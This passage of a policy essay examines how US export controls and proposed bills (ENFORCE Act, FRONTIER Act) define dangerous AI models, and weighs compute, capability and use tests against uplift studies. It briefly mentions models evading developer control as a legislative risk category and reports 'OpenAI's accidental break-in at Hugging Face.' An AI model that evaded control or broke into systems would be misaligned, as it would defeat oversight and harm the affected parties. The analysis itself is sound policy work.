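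The exemption also conflicts somewhat with BIS's own list of threats. Officials named weaponised disinformation as a danger, and a social media recommender determines how many people see a false story. BIS could answer that it is exempting the ordinary business of showing people products and videos, which contributes little to missile development. That answer is reasonable for an online shop but weaker for a social network under the influence of a hostile government.

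The rule's origin is also unusual. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen. The public has 60 days to comment, and data-centre companies can use that time to explain whether they can distinguish recommender systems from other workloads.

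### Whose security a rule protects

China has applied export controls to recommendation technology. In August 2020, its commerce and technology ministries added 23 items to their list of prohibited and restricted exports, according to TechNode's *Bytedance to obey China tech export rule as TikTok sale nears* (2020). One was a "personalized information push service based on data analysis", which resembled the technology of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. ByteDance was then negotiating the sale of TikTok's American business, and it promised to comply strictly with the list.

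Chinese commentators presented this as self-defence. *China's updated rule on tech exports 'to better protect firms'* (He, 2020) cites experts who called the catalogue "a precise lever" for challenging technology deals that might harm the country's rights or the interests of Chinese companies abroad. So Beijing restricted the technology because a foreign buyer might take a commercial advantage from China, with no suggestion that anyone would use it as a weapon.

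American lawmakers have also considered a recommender dangerous when a Chinese company ran it for American users. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market. The law ruled out any sale that left ByteDance and TikTok cooperating on the recommendation algorithm. Two years later BIS described commercial recommenders as a lesser threat when discussing the chips that Chinese companies rent. These positions are compatible because Congress was worried about foreign influence over Americans, and BIS about Chinese military power.

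Whether recommendation technology is a threat depends on how it is used, so a usable definition has to specify who would use it, against whom, and with what result. If a rule only names disinformation or surveillance as a threat, an exporter cannot tell whether it covers a newspaper's comment filter or a shop's cameras.

### Uses that nobody can see at the time of sale

An export control based on use works best when the use is fixed by the time of the sale. An order for a part that fits only one missile reveals a good deal about the buyer's plans. The seller of a general AI model learns almost nothing about intended use from a subscription, and the subscriber may not have decided on one yet.

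Dishonest customers make this worse. Because nobody can verify a customer's purpose, officials sometimes rely on the destination and the parent company instead. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would divert them. BIS exempted companies with American headquarters or an American parent if the exporter files reports.

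Defenders of use controls have three replies. The most familiar is that providers can check customers before serving them. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Federal Register, 2025) sets out "bright-line rules" for chip fabricators, who must vet new customers and report on transactions with those that pose a higher risk. An AI provider could do the same for customers who want huge volumes or specialised cyber tools, but it would learn little from asking ordinary users to state their intentions.

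Monitoring can reveal uses that applicants conceal on a form. Anthropic caught the 2025 espionage campaign because the spies were using a model on its service. Meta could not monitor ChatBIT this way, and the public learned about it from the researchers' own papers. Officials can therefore realistically enforce a use rule on a hosted model, but the provider has to examine the requests of lawyers, journalists and foreign governments who have done nothing wrong.

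Monitoring also produces many false alarms when the dangerous use is rare. Suppose a provider has a million foreign accounts, 100 of which belong to hostile intelligence services. A system that catches 99 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would produce 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one flagged account in a hundred would be hostile, so an alert would hardly amount to knowledge under the EAR. It would justify human review and perhaps a request for proof that the customer owns the systems it is testing.

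Officials can also turn a promise about use into licence conditions that someone can check. Under conditions for chip sales to China in the Federal Register (2026), the recipient must screen its customers rigorously to stop barred parties from using the chips remotely. An independent laboratory must also check every shipment before it leaves the United States. Because the laboratory can confirm only what a chip does, preventing misuse depends mostly on the customer screening.

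Pre-approval is a lighter version of the same idea. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* offered trusted data centres a standing authorisation to receive controlled items if they met certain conditions. Honest operators don't have to apply for every shipment, and they have a reason to behave well because BIS can withdraw the authorisation.

The November rule's licence requirement also covers later changes of use. Morrison Foerster notes that it can bind a data centre that took no part in the original sale, and that mixing American chips into a foreign-made system does not remove the requirement. The same condition would suit a hosted model, because the provider can see some changes in what a customer does and can stop the service. It would be much less effective for exported weights, because once a recipient runs its own copy, enforcement depends on inspections that a hostile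 recipient can refuse. A licensing office should therefore decide whether to license the weights on the assumption that the recipient might use them for anything the model can do.

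## Telling a demonstrated threat from a speculative one

Officials who assume the worst about a recipient still need evidence that the model can do what they fear. Some of that evidence will be a forecast, because a licence is meant to prevent something that has not happened yet. A criterion becomes speculative when nobody can check whether a product meets it, or when no test result could persuade officials that the product is harmless. ECCN 4E091 had only the second problem, because a developer could count its training operations but could not have avoided the licence requirement by passing a safety test.

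### The ENFORCE Act

U.S. Congress' *ENFORCE Act* (2024), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in the House that May, had both problems. It would have let the President require licences for exporting "covered artificial intelligence systems" and for work by Americans anywhere in the world that might support such systems. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May, and LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) lists no later action. The full House never voted on the bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

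As introduced, the bill had a temporary definition, which would apply until the Commerce Secretary wrote a permanent one within a year. A system could qualify in any of three ways:

- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to American national security and foreign policy.
- It "could foreseeably be modified" to perform that well.
- It "can reasonably be expected" to do so, for example because of its "technical similarity or equivalent performance" to models that gained such abilities unexpectedly.

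Testers can measure how well a system performs today, but foreseeable modification is much harder to assess. President Biden's order on AI had covered models that people could "easily" modify, which limits the effort involved. The bill's word, "foreseeably", excludes only unexpected changes. For example, it is foreseeable that a foreign army could spend three years and $100 million turning a translation model into an intelligence tool. The bill did not specify who would make the change, with what data or at what cost.

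"Technical similarity" has no clear limit either. Nearly all large language models use the same kind of network, the transformer, so even GPT-2 is technically similar to any later model that proves dangerous. Equivalent performance is a better criterion because two models can be compared on the same test. But the bill joined the two phrases with "or", so similarity alone might have been enough.

Luna worried about face-recognition software because armies can use the same technology to track people in a conflict zone. The bill named weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks and the evasion of human control as serious risks. But ACLU (2024), in a letter that three other civil-liberties and technology groups signed, pointed out that the words "such as by" made these only examples. A court might still have limited the definition to similarly serious dangers, which would probably have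 excluded an airport camera system. But an exporter needs an answer before it ships the product, and court rulings usually come years later.

Luna also warned that the similarity wording could cover models still in development, so a laboratory might have to wait for several agencies before continuing its research. The sponsors tried to reassure developers through a House Foreign Affairs Committee press release, *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill Giving Admin Authority to Export Control*. It suggested that the bill gave BIS no authority over existing systems, but the introduced text did not exempt them.

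SIIA's *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024), a letter from the software industry's main trade association, argued that there were no agreed baselines for evaluating the risks in the bill. This was a fair description of the science at the time. The letter also described the covered systems as "constantly learning", which is less accurate, since a model's weights normally stay the same until its developer updates them.

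### Acting before the proof arrives

The bill's supporters argued that officials needed the power to act early. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) warned that without the bill, American companies could sell dangerous systems to Chinese companies "with no way for BIS to respond". It added that BIS would not have to use its new powers and could design controls that did little harm to innovation. The warning was somewhat overstated, because eight months later BIS wrote ECCN 4E091 under existing law, though no court tested its authority to do so.

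A better argument for broad wording is that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, and good evidence takes longer to produce than a new model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a laboratory trial that took four people more than a year to set up and run. Four frontier models came out while the participants were working. METR thinks officials can rely on slow trials if a company can tighten a model's safeguards afterwards, but not if it can't reverse the release.

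The cost of a temporary hold also has to come into the decision. Suppose officials see a probability p that a model has a dangerous ability, a leak of its weights would then cause harm H, and holding the weights in the country costs C. If the hold would prevent the leak, it is worth imposing when:

p × H > C

If a 60-day hold costs $20 million and the harm would be $10 billion, the hold is worthwhile at any probability above 0.2 per cent, so waiting for proof would be a mistake. But if officials imagine harm of $10 trillion, a probability of one in 500,000 is enough to justify the hold, and almost any product could meet that standard. An argument for controls based on catastrophic harm therefore needs some evidence for the probability it assumes.

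A reasonable compromise is to require more evidence for longer restrictions. A strong warning sign could justify holding unreleased weights for a few weeks while testers examine the model, but a permanent control would need their results. The ENFORCE Act made no such distinction, so a licence requirement based on foreseeable modification could last as long as someone could imagine that modification.

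### The statutory test for emerging technologies

Congress had already written a test for new technologies in section 1758 of ECRA (50 U.S.C. § 4817), which requires the President to lead a regular interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies". A technology qualifies if it is essential to national security and does not already fall into certain categories of critical technology, such as munitions. ECRA doesn't define "emerging" or "foundational", and in 2022 BIS stopped trying to distinguish the two.

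The agencies must use several kinds of information, including public and classified sources, and take three factors into account:

- how far foreign countries have developed the technology
- how controls might affect its development in the United States
- how well controls would limit its spread abroad

They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment. After a technology has been through this process, the Commerce Secretary must require a licence for at least the countries under an American embargo, including an arms embargo. When deciding how strict to be elsewhere, the Secretary must consider likely end uses and end users. Congress also allowed interim controls, which Commerce used against Anthropic in June 2026, but set no deadline for ending them.

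The three factors help officials reject futile or expensive controls. Cremean applies them to AI and concludes that controls have marginal benefits at best, so officials should write them narrowly. But none of the factors is about whether the technology is dangerous. Only the phrase "essential to the national security" addresses that, and a technology can be essential because the American army needs it, even if no enemy could do much harm with it. Congress also told an advisory committee to identify technologies that people might develop over the next five or ten years, which invites some speculation.

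BIS began the process in November 2018 by asking the public about 14 broad categories of technology. Under AI and machine learning, it listed 11 examples, including neural networks, computer vision, speech recognition, machine translation, teaching systems and game playing. These covered a phone's dictation feature, a language course and a chess program. Exporters could have applied the list quite easily, but it would have covered nearly every AI product.

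BIS was asking for help in narrowing the categories, not proposing to license all of them. The narrowing went slowly. *Export controls on emerging and foundational technologies still not in place* reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, criticised the Commerce Department for not carrying out the law. BIS defined one AI product during this period, the geospatial software, but developers could easily avoid that definition.

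### A definition of AI weaponisation

Gupta and Reddie, who criticise compute thresholds for having no settled harm behind them, offer a definition that starts with the harm. Its logic is:

Weaponisation = (intentional use or immediate capability) and (harm, asymmetric advantage or material facilitation)

A system needs to meet only one condition in each bracket. One condition is intentional use, which distinguishes a terrorist from a toxicologist who studies the same chemicals. Because intent is hard to prove, the definition also covers any system with an "objective immediate capability" to cause the effects in the second bracket. A model that can produce working attacks on unknown software flaws would therefore qualify, whatever its developer intended.

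The harm can be physical, digital or psychological. Digital harm includes destroying data or disabling a power grid. Psychological harm includes large-scale propaganda and deepfakes designed to incite violence, disrupt civic processes or imitate official communications.

An asymmetric advantage lets a smaller force neutralise a larger one. Gupta and Reddie would include systems for intelligence analysis, logistics and electronic warfare if they could plausibly change the outcome of a war, but not routine commercial improvements. Material facilitation means reducing the skill, time or resources an attacker needs. The effect must be immediate or achievable with "low-resource modifications".

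Gupta and Reddie illustrate this limit with a crop-monitoring model. If the model would need substantial retraining or a new architecture to recognise military targets, it does not count as weaponised, even though someone could eventually convert it. It might have counted as weaponised under the ENFORCE Act, because the conversion is foreseeable. Gupta and Reddie's definition is better here because it takes into account how much work the conversion would require.

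However, they do not specify how much retraining is "substantial". A model that has learned to recognise fields, roads and buildings from above may need only a few thousand labelled pictures to recognise vehicles. Public collections of such pictures exist, and Gupta and Reddie suggest using one, xView, to test target recognition. Two careful engineers could therefore disagree about the paper's own example. Officials could settle the matter by setting a limit on retraining compute. For instance, they could control the model if testers using public data can make it recognise military vehicles to a set standard within 100 chip-hours.

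Some of the other terms are harder to fix. A program that plans deliveries for supermarkets can also plan supplies for an army, and nobody can know before a war whether it will change the outcome. The drone guidance that Ukraine uses against a larger army would meet the definition, so an export rule would still need to distinguish between recipients. Gupta and Reddie also say the definition can exclude a large model with benign uses if there are no "credible misuse scenarios". But a general model that can attack software can do so whatever it is normally used for, so the result depends on who decides which scenarios are credible.

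They want benchmarks to settle such questions. Each would specify its data, measure of success, test conditions and hardware. A cyber benchmark, for example, would measure how quickly and how often a model produces working attacks in an isolated environment, with and without access to the target's source code. CAISI would design the tests, and a secure government-backed computing facility would run them, so companies would not have to hand their models to a competitor. If a dangerous task became possible on mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds immediately.

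The proposal would make the definition much easier to apply. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that developers could tailor their models to the benchmarks and that central testing could become a bottleneck. They would also require exporters of advanced capabilities to show that those capabilities do not materially increase risk. This would be hard to show because a model can pass every existing test and still help with something the tests don't cover.

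### What a model adds

A benchmark shows what a model can do, but an attacker may have other ways to do the same thing. Marginal uplift is the difference that the model makes:

Uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success without it

Suppose one model raises a group's chance of success at a task from 30 to 33 per cent, and another raises a different group's chance from 1 to 10 per cent. The second model adds three times as many percentage points, although its users still fail more often.

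The ACLU relied on this idea when it argued in a 2024 letter that there was only "speculative supposition" that AI appreciably increased the risks the ENFORCE Act addresses beyond what already existed. The objection was serious then, but the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025 makes it much weaker for hacking.

A study's result depends on what attackers are assumed to have without the model. Most studies compare the model with ordinary internet searches. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection, instead compared an early version of Beam with Kimi K3. Ten novices used each model to write a plan for a hypothetical biological threat. Kimi K3 is a sensible baseline if attackers can already download it. Reflection acknowledged that results from 20 people are very uncertain.

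Comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide a large change. If ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% relative to the previous model, no single release looks alarming, but the chance ends up 2.6 times as high as at the start. Officials should therefore also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year.

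Uplift also differs between users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, notes that states may gain relatively little because they already have experts and equipment, but that even a small gain by a state could matter more. The largest trials have tested novices, which is a problem for export controls because they are mostly aimed at governments and large organisations. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run.

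### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful public test of biological uplift, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Assessors did not know which participants had used AI.

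| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily have been due to chance. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and a later analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small hindrance and a substantial benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

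The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to detect a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. The models tested are also well over a year old, and newer ones may do better.

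Tests of computer-based tasks give a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A rule that required only "significant uplift" could therefore cover a model on the basis of one study and exclude it on the basis of the other. The rule has to specify whether uplift means help with answering questions, writing a plan or doing the work by hand.

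The laboratory trial also shows how evidence can change a claim about risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey that asked 30 skilled forecasters and 47 specialists in biosecurity or virology to predict the trial's result. According to METR, the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

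### Five tests of a usable criterion

An exporter should be able to apply a criterion before shipping. "Foreseeably modified" does not meet this requirement because it depends on what other people might do later. A capability test can meet it if the exporter can run the test or order it from an approved laboratory.

Two competent assessors should also reach the same answer, but the percentage of products they agree on can overstate their consistency. Suppose two officials each review the same 100 products and decide to control ten, but only five are on both lists. They agree on 90 products, yet disagree on ten of the 15 that either would control. BIS could test for this before adopting a definition by having separate teams apply it to the same sample of products.

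In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had several experts score each plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack without knowing whether its author had used AI. If two scores for a plan differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale, another expert joined the assessment.

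A criterion also has to specify the harm, because a product can be impressive without adding to a particular danger. In the Amazon study, 527 people with limited training wrote plans using the model, internet search, or search followed by the model. In each of the four fields, experts judged that the model gave expert-level instruction in at least 19 per cent of the assisted plans. But it made a material difference over internet search only in the radiological field. Only that field would have met a criterion based on marginal uplift over search, whereas all four would have met one based on expert-level answers.

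A test of whether a model is dangerous must be able to show that it isn't, so officials need to choose the threshold before they see the results. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues required a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scoring range, both when people wrote a new plan and when they revised an old one. Amazon's model no longer exceeded this threshold after the company added safeguards. The plans were hypothetical, and Amazon was testing its own model. A licensing office could use the same method but would want outside testers.

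Finally, a criterion needs a revision date, because both the models and the baseline change. Officials should have to renew the control with new evidence or let it expire.

Applying these tests to five existing definitions gives mixed results:

| Definition | Exporter can apply it in advance | Two assessors would agree | Names the harm | Evidence can clear a product | Date for revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
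| ENFORCE Act, temporary version | Only for present performance | Unlikely for "similarity" | Partly, through examples | Doubtful if someone could still modify it | Yes, within a year |
| BIS's AI categories of 2018 | Yes, but most AI products qualify | Usually | No | No | No |
| ECCN 4E091 | Usually | Usually, except near the threshold | No | No | No |
| Geospatial software entry | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, after a year |
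| Gupta and Reddie's definition | Only after testing | In clear cases | Yes, in broad terms | Yes for capability, less so for intent | No, but they want continuous testing |

ECCN 4E091 and the geospatial entry are easy to apply because BIS defined them by product. Gupta and Reddie describe the harm, so exporters need a test to tell which products can cause it. BIS could, for example, control a closed model for 12 months if the model raised a specified group of users' success rate on a specified task by at least 15 percentage points over the best published model. That rule could pass all five tests, but it would be slow to apply. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper benchmarks are reliable enough to use on new models between trials.

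## Joining a model test to a use test

A model test cannot show what a particular buyer will do with the model, and a buyer can lie about how they will use it. Officials can combine the two tests so that each makes up for some of the other's mistakes, but which mistakes remain depends largely on how they combine them.

### Three ways to combine them

Call the model test M and the use test U. A model meets M if it reaches a set level of compute or capability. An export meets U if the exporter knows that the recipient has a dangerous use in mind. The widest rule requires a licence when an export meets either test:

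Licence needed = M or U

American export law already works roughly like this, because an item may need a licence under either its entry on the Commerce Control List or the end-use rules in Part 744. This approach errs towards false positives. A powerful model would need a licence even if a foreign hospital wanted it for patient notes, and the seller of a much weaker model would still have to watch for suspicious buyers.

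The narrowest rule requires both:

Licence needed = M and U

BIS uses this structure in § 744.21 for China, where an item must be on a special list and have a military use or user. A rule like this is prone to false negatives, because a buyer can escape it by choosing a model just below the threshold or by hiding the intended use.

A government can also begin with a broad control on models and exempt certain uses or recipients, here called E:

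Licence needed = M and not E

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick kept the control on Mythos 5 but exempted a list of trusted organisations. BIS's recommender exemption does the same for chips, but it exempts a use instead of named organisations.

Requiring proof of a dangerous use ("M and U") differs from exempting harmless uses ("M and not E") when the seller does not know what the customer will use the model for. The sale goes ahead under "M and U", but under "M and not E" the customer needs a licence until it shows that it qualifies for the exemption.

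Some invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. Suppose exporters plan 10,000 exports, of which 100 are dangerous. The model test misses 20 per cent of the dangerous exports and wrongly catches 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The use test misses 40 per cent, because buyers lie, and wrongly catches 5 per cent. The exemption covers 80 per cent of harmless exports, but 10 per cent of dangerous buyers also get into it. If the errors are independent, "M or U" misses 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 per cent, of the dangerous exports. The other results follow in the same way:

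| Rule | Dangerous exports missed, of 100 | Harmless exports caught, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| M alone | 20 | 990 |
| U alone | 40 | 495 |
| M or U | 8 | 1,436 |
| M and U | 52 | 50 |
| M and not E | 28 | 198 |

The two tests' errors are unlikely to be independent in practice. An intelligence service that knows how to find a model below the threshold probably also knows how to set up a convincing front company. If every export that the model test missed also got past the use test, "M or U" would miss 20 dangerous exports instead of 8.

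The exemption rule does well here only because few dangerous buyers get into the exemption. If half of them did, it would miss 60, which is worse than requiring both tests. Exemptions for named recipients are usually harder for dangerous buyers to get into than exemptions for uses, because a provider can match a customer to a list but can't see whether a system described as a recommender is one. But a list of names tends to favour organisations that officials already know. A small water company may need a cyberdefence model as much as a large bank does and never get onto the list.

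Luna's original proposal amounts to "M or U" with an exemption for low-risk commercial applications. Luna also suggested narrowing the law to uses with a specific, identifiable risk, such as autonomous drones and targeting systems. That version would have only a use test.

### How three proposals in Congress define their models

Members of Congress have made three proposals in 2026 that single out powerful models. All three concern domestic oversight rather than export licensing, and cover what developers must do when they build or release a model. Officials could still use the definitions in an export rule.

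The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) has the most detailed model definition. It defines a foundation model as an AI model with a broad training dataset that its developer designed for "generality of output" and that people can adapt to many distinct tasks. A foundation model becomes a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

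This is narrower than ECCN 4E091, which covered any AI model at 10^26 operations or above, however specialised. Developers are also getting used to that threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January, uses it too (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*).

*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the threshold as adjustable, but officials could only raise it, as with ECCN 4E091. They would have to review it at least every two years and aim it at the models that present catastrophic risk, accounting for more efficient algorithms and hardware. If better algorithms produced a dangerous model with only 5 × 10^25 operations, officials could not bring it under the Act by regulation.

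The bill defines catastrophic risk separately, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon in a way "that is not publicly available", carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

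The definition excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". So a developer could not use this exclusion to excuse a dangerous answer on the grounds that users can get the same answer from Kimi K3. That baseline makes sense for domestic oversight, since otherwise developers could cite each careless release to excuse the next one. An export control needs a different baseline, because a licence requirement can't stop foreign buyers from getting what they can already download.

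However, the definition of harm does not decide which models the bill covers. The bill excludes a biological model trained with 10^24 operations even if the model could help kill thousands of people. The heavier duties also depend on the developer's size. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, while a "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Each tier adds to the duties of the one below, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This spares small companies audit costs, but it would work poorly for export control because a small company's weights are just as useful to whoever obtains them.

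Senate negotiators have taken a different approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report that their draft would cover models with the most advanced capabilities, and that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are the American companies that have them. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a release, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The senators had not published a text.

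"Most advanced" is a relative test, like the "state-of-the-art" condition reported for the White House framework. The draft may still end up including a number or a benchmark. The negotiators were also arguing over who should run the safety tests.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September. Mills reports that the bill would require developers of the most powerful models to give the National Security Agency full access before release, so that the agency could test whether the models would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This would replace the voluntary review of covered frontier models with a compulsory one. Three months earlier, in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), Gottheimer had complained that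 the voluntary version "lacks real teeth". He wanted developers to share models that "exhibit dangerous capabilities".

That wording would be awkward as a legal trigger, because the government needs access to a model to find out whether it has those capabilities. A first filter such as training compute would avoid this problem.

The proposals have made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July and lists nothing later. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, had hoped for a committee vote in September and, after OpenAI's accidental break-in at Hugging Face, for new language on containing models. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes AI bills as still in committee,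 with a new Congress due to convene in January. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

Two other pending bills do concern exports, but neither defines a dangerous model. One is the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January. The other, described in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole* (2026), would help cloud companies identify customers and report misuse of advanced chips.

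### Seven cases

To compare the criteria on real products, each test needs a definite form:

- The compute test covers a product if training it, or the model inside it, took at least 10^26 operations.
- The capability test covers a product if testers who try to get round its safeguards can use it to take over an unseen network of about 20 computers in three of ten attempts. It also covers a product that raises a specified group's success at a specified biological task by 15 percentage points over the best published model.
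- The use test covers an export if the exporter knows that the recipient will use it for weapons of mass destruction, unauthorised hacking, or military or intelligence work for the armed forces of a listed country such as China.

Assume the frontier model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and meets the capability test. The bank's tool sends transactions to the hosted model and returns only a risk score. Someone has privately fine-tuned the published model for hacking, using little extra compute, and the fine-tuned version meets the capability test. The drone model is for the army of a listed country.

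| Case | Compute test | Capability test | Use test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model offered through an online service | Controlled: false positive for most customers | Controlled: false positive for most customers | Not controlled: false negative for a disguised spy |
| Bank's fraud tool built on that model | Controlled: false positive | Not controlled: correct | Not controlled: correct |
| Published model, fine-tuned for hacking | Not controlled: false negative | Controlled: correct | False negative if the buyer hides its purpose |
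| Small drone-targeting model | Not controlled: false negative | Not controlled: false negative | Controlled: correct |
| Face recognition sold to airports and shops | Not controlled: correct | Not controlled: correct | Not controlled: correct |
| Biological design model trained with 10^24 operations | Not controlled: false negative | Controlled: correct for an unknown buyer, false positive for an ordinary drug company | False negative if the buyer hides its purpose |
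| Shopping recommender | False positive if training passes 10^26, otherwise correct | Not controlled: correct | Not controlled: correct |

The compute test does worst on these cases, partly for reasons officials could fix. President Biden's order on AI set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, which might have covered the design model. The FRONTIER Act's requirement of general output would exclude a very large recommender. But no threshold would cover the drone model without also covering an enormous number of ordinary programs.

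Whether the bank's tool needs a licence depends on how the bank receives it. If the supplier installed the weights on the bank's own computers in another country, a skilled employee might be able to extract the whole model. Testers would then have to test the weights, and the supplier would rightly need a licence under the capability test, even though the product still only scores transactions.

If the original published model could already take over the test network, requiring a licence for the fine-tuned version would achieve very little, because a foreign buyer could download the original. The hacking test should therefore measure what the fine-tuning added. The biological test already makes this kind of comparison, using the best published model as its baseline.

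All three tests correctly leave face recognition, Luna's main example of a product that a careless law would catch, uncontrolled because none of them depends on what someone could later turn it into. But this result is correct only for the buyers in the table. If a distributor resold the software to a police force that was filling internment camps, none of the tests would stop the sale. To stop it, officials would have to put the police force on the Entity List or add repression to the list of controlled uses.

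Some combinations do better than any test alone. If M is the capability test, "M or U" controls all four of the products that could do serious harm: the frontier model, the fine-tuned model, the drone model and the biological model. It does not control the bank, the airport or the shop, but it does control many harmless customers who use the frontier model or the biological model for ordinary work. "M and U" would exempt those customers, but it would miss the drone model, which has none of the dangerous abilities that the capability test measures.

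Exemptions can help with those customers if they apply only to the model test:

Licence needed = (M and not E) or U

Under this rule, a drug company that officials had vetted could use the biological model without a licence. It would need one if the supplier learned that the company was working on a nerve agent, because the use test has no exemptions. Ordinary accounts on the frontier service could also qualify for an exemption if the developer kept its safeguards on and limited how many answers each customer could collect. The drone model would still need a licence because of its use.

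The rule would exempt some dangerous users, such as a spy with a small account and no suspicious activity, or a weapons programme that passed the vetting. Officials would also need a way to decide which products must be tested. Compute would work as the criterion for large general models, but a developer of a smaller model might have to test it if its training data were mainly biological or if it were fine-tuned to find software flaws.

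### Delay and foreign researchers

A wide definition first affects the licensing office. Judging by its deemed-export figures, BIS received roughly 33,000 applications of all kinds in 2019. If a vague definition led to one application each for 1 per cent of the roughly 900,000 models on Hugging Face, BIS would receive 9,000 more, an increase of 27 per cent. Most would concern harmless products, leaving officials less time for the few that mattered.

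Each application would also take time. A 90-day wait uses up half the life of a model that its developer replaces after six months, but less than 3 per cent of the life of a machine tool that lasts ten years.

Export controls would affect foreign researchers even if nobody sent a model abroad, because of the rules on deemed exports. Luna cites National Science Foundation figures from 2021, when 83 per cent of the doctorates international students earned in the United States were in science and engineering. Luna also gives figures of 59 per cent for computer science, 60 per cent for engineering and 54 per cent for mathematics and statistics. These add up to more than 100, so they must be international students' share of the degrees in each field, probably at doctoral level.

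On those figures, about six of the ten doctoral students in a typical computer science group would be international. A university might need a separate licence for each of them before the group could work with a controlled model. A department with 200 such students would add 200 applications, or 15 per cent of all deemed-export applications in 2019. Luna fears that AI research would shift from universities to companies as a result. Universities carry out 46 per cent of American basic research, so the loss could be considerable.

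The effect may be smaller for several reasons. The EAR do not cover published models, which academics use heavily, or fundamental research that a university intends to publish. Students with green cards are exempt from the deemed-export rules, and a government could license nationals of friendly countries as a group. The worst case is a laboratory that borrows a closed model's weights from a company under a confidentiality agreement, and outside safety researchers need to do this kind of work.

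### Lost customers and the cost of a miss

The June order shows how an overly broad control can harm customers. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year from foreign businesses. It would lose about $49 million in sales during an 18-day shutdown. If customers who provide a tenth of that revenue then switched suppliers for good, the developer would lose a further $100 million a year, and within six months that loss would exceed the sales lost during the shutdown.

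Some of those customers would run Kimi or GLM on their own computers rather than move to another American company, since the same order could cut off that company's models too. This would hurt security as well as sales, because no American company could then watch for misuse as Anthropic did in 2025. A control that is too wide can therefore also produce false negatives.

Missing a dangerous export can cost far more than any of this. A catastrophe on the FRONTIER Act's scale could cost $1 billion or more, though not every dangerous export leads to one.

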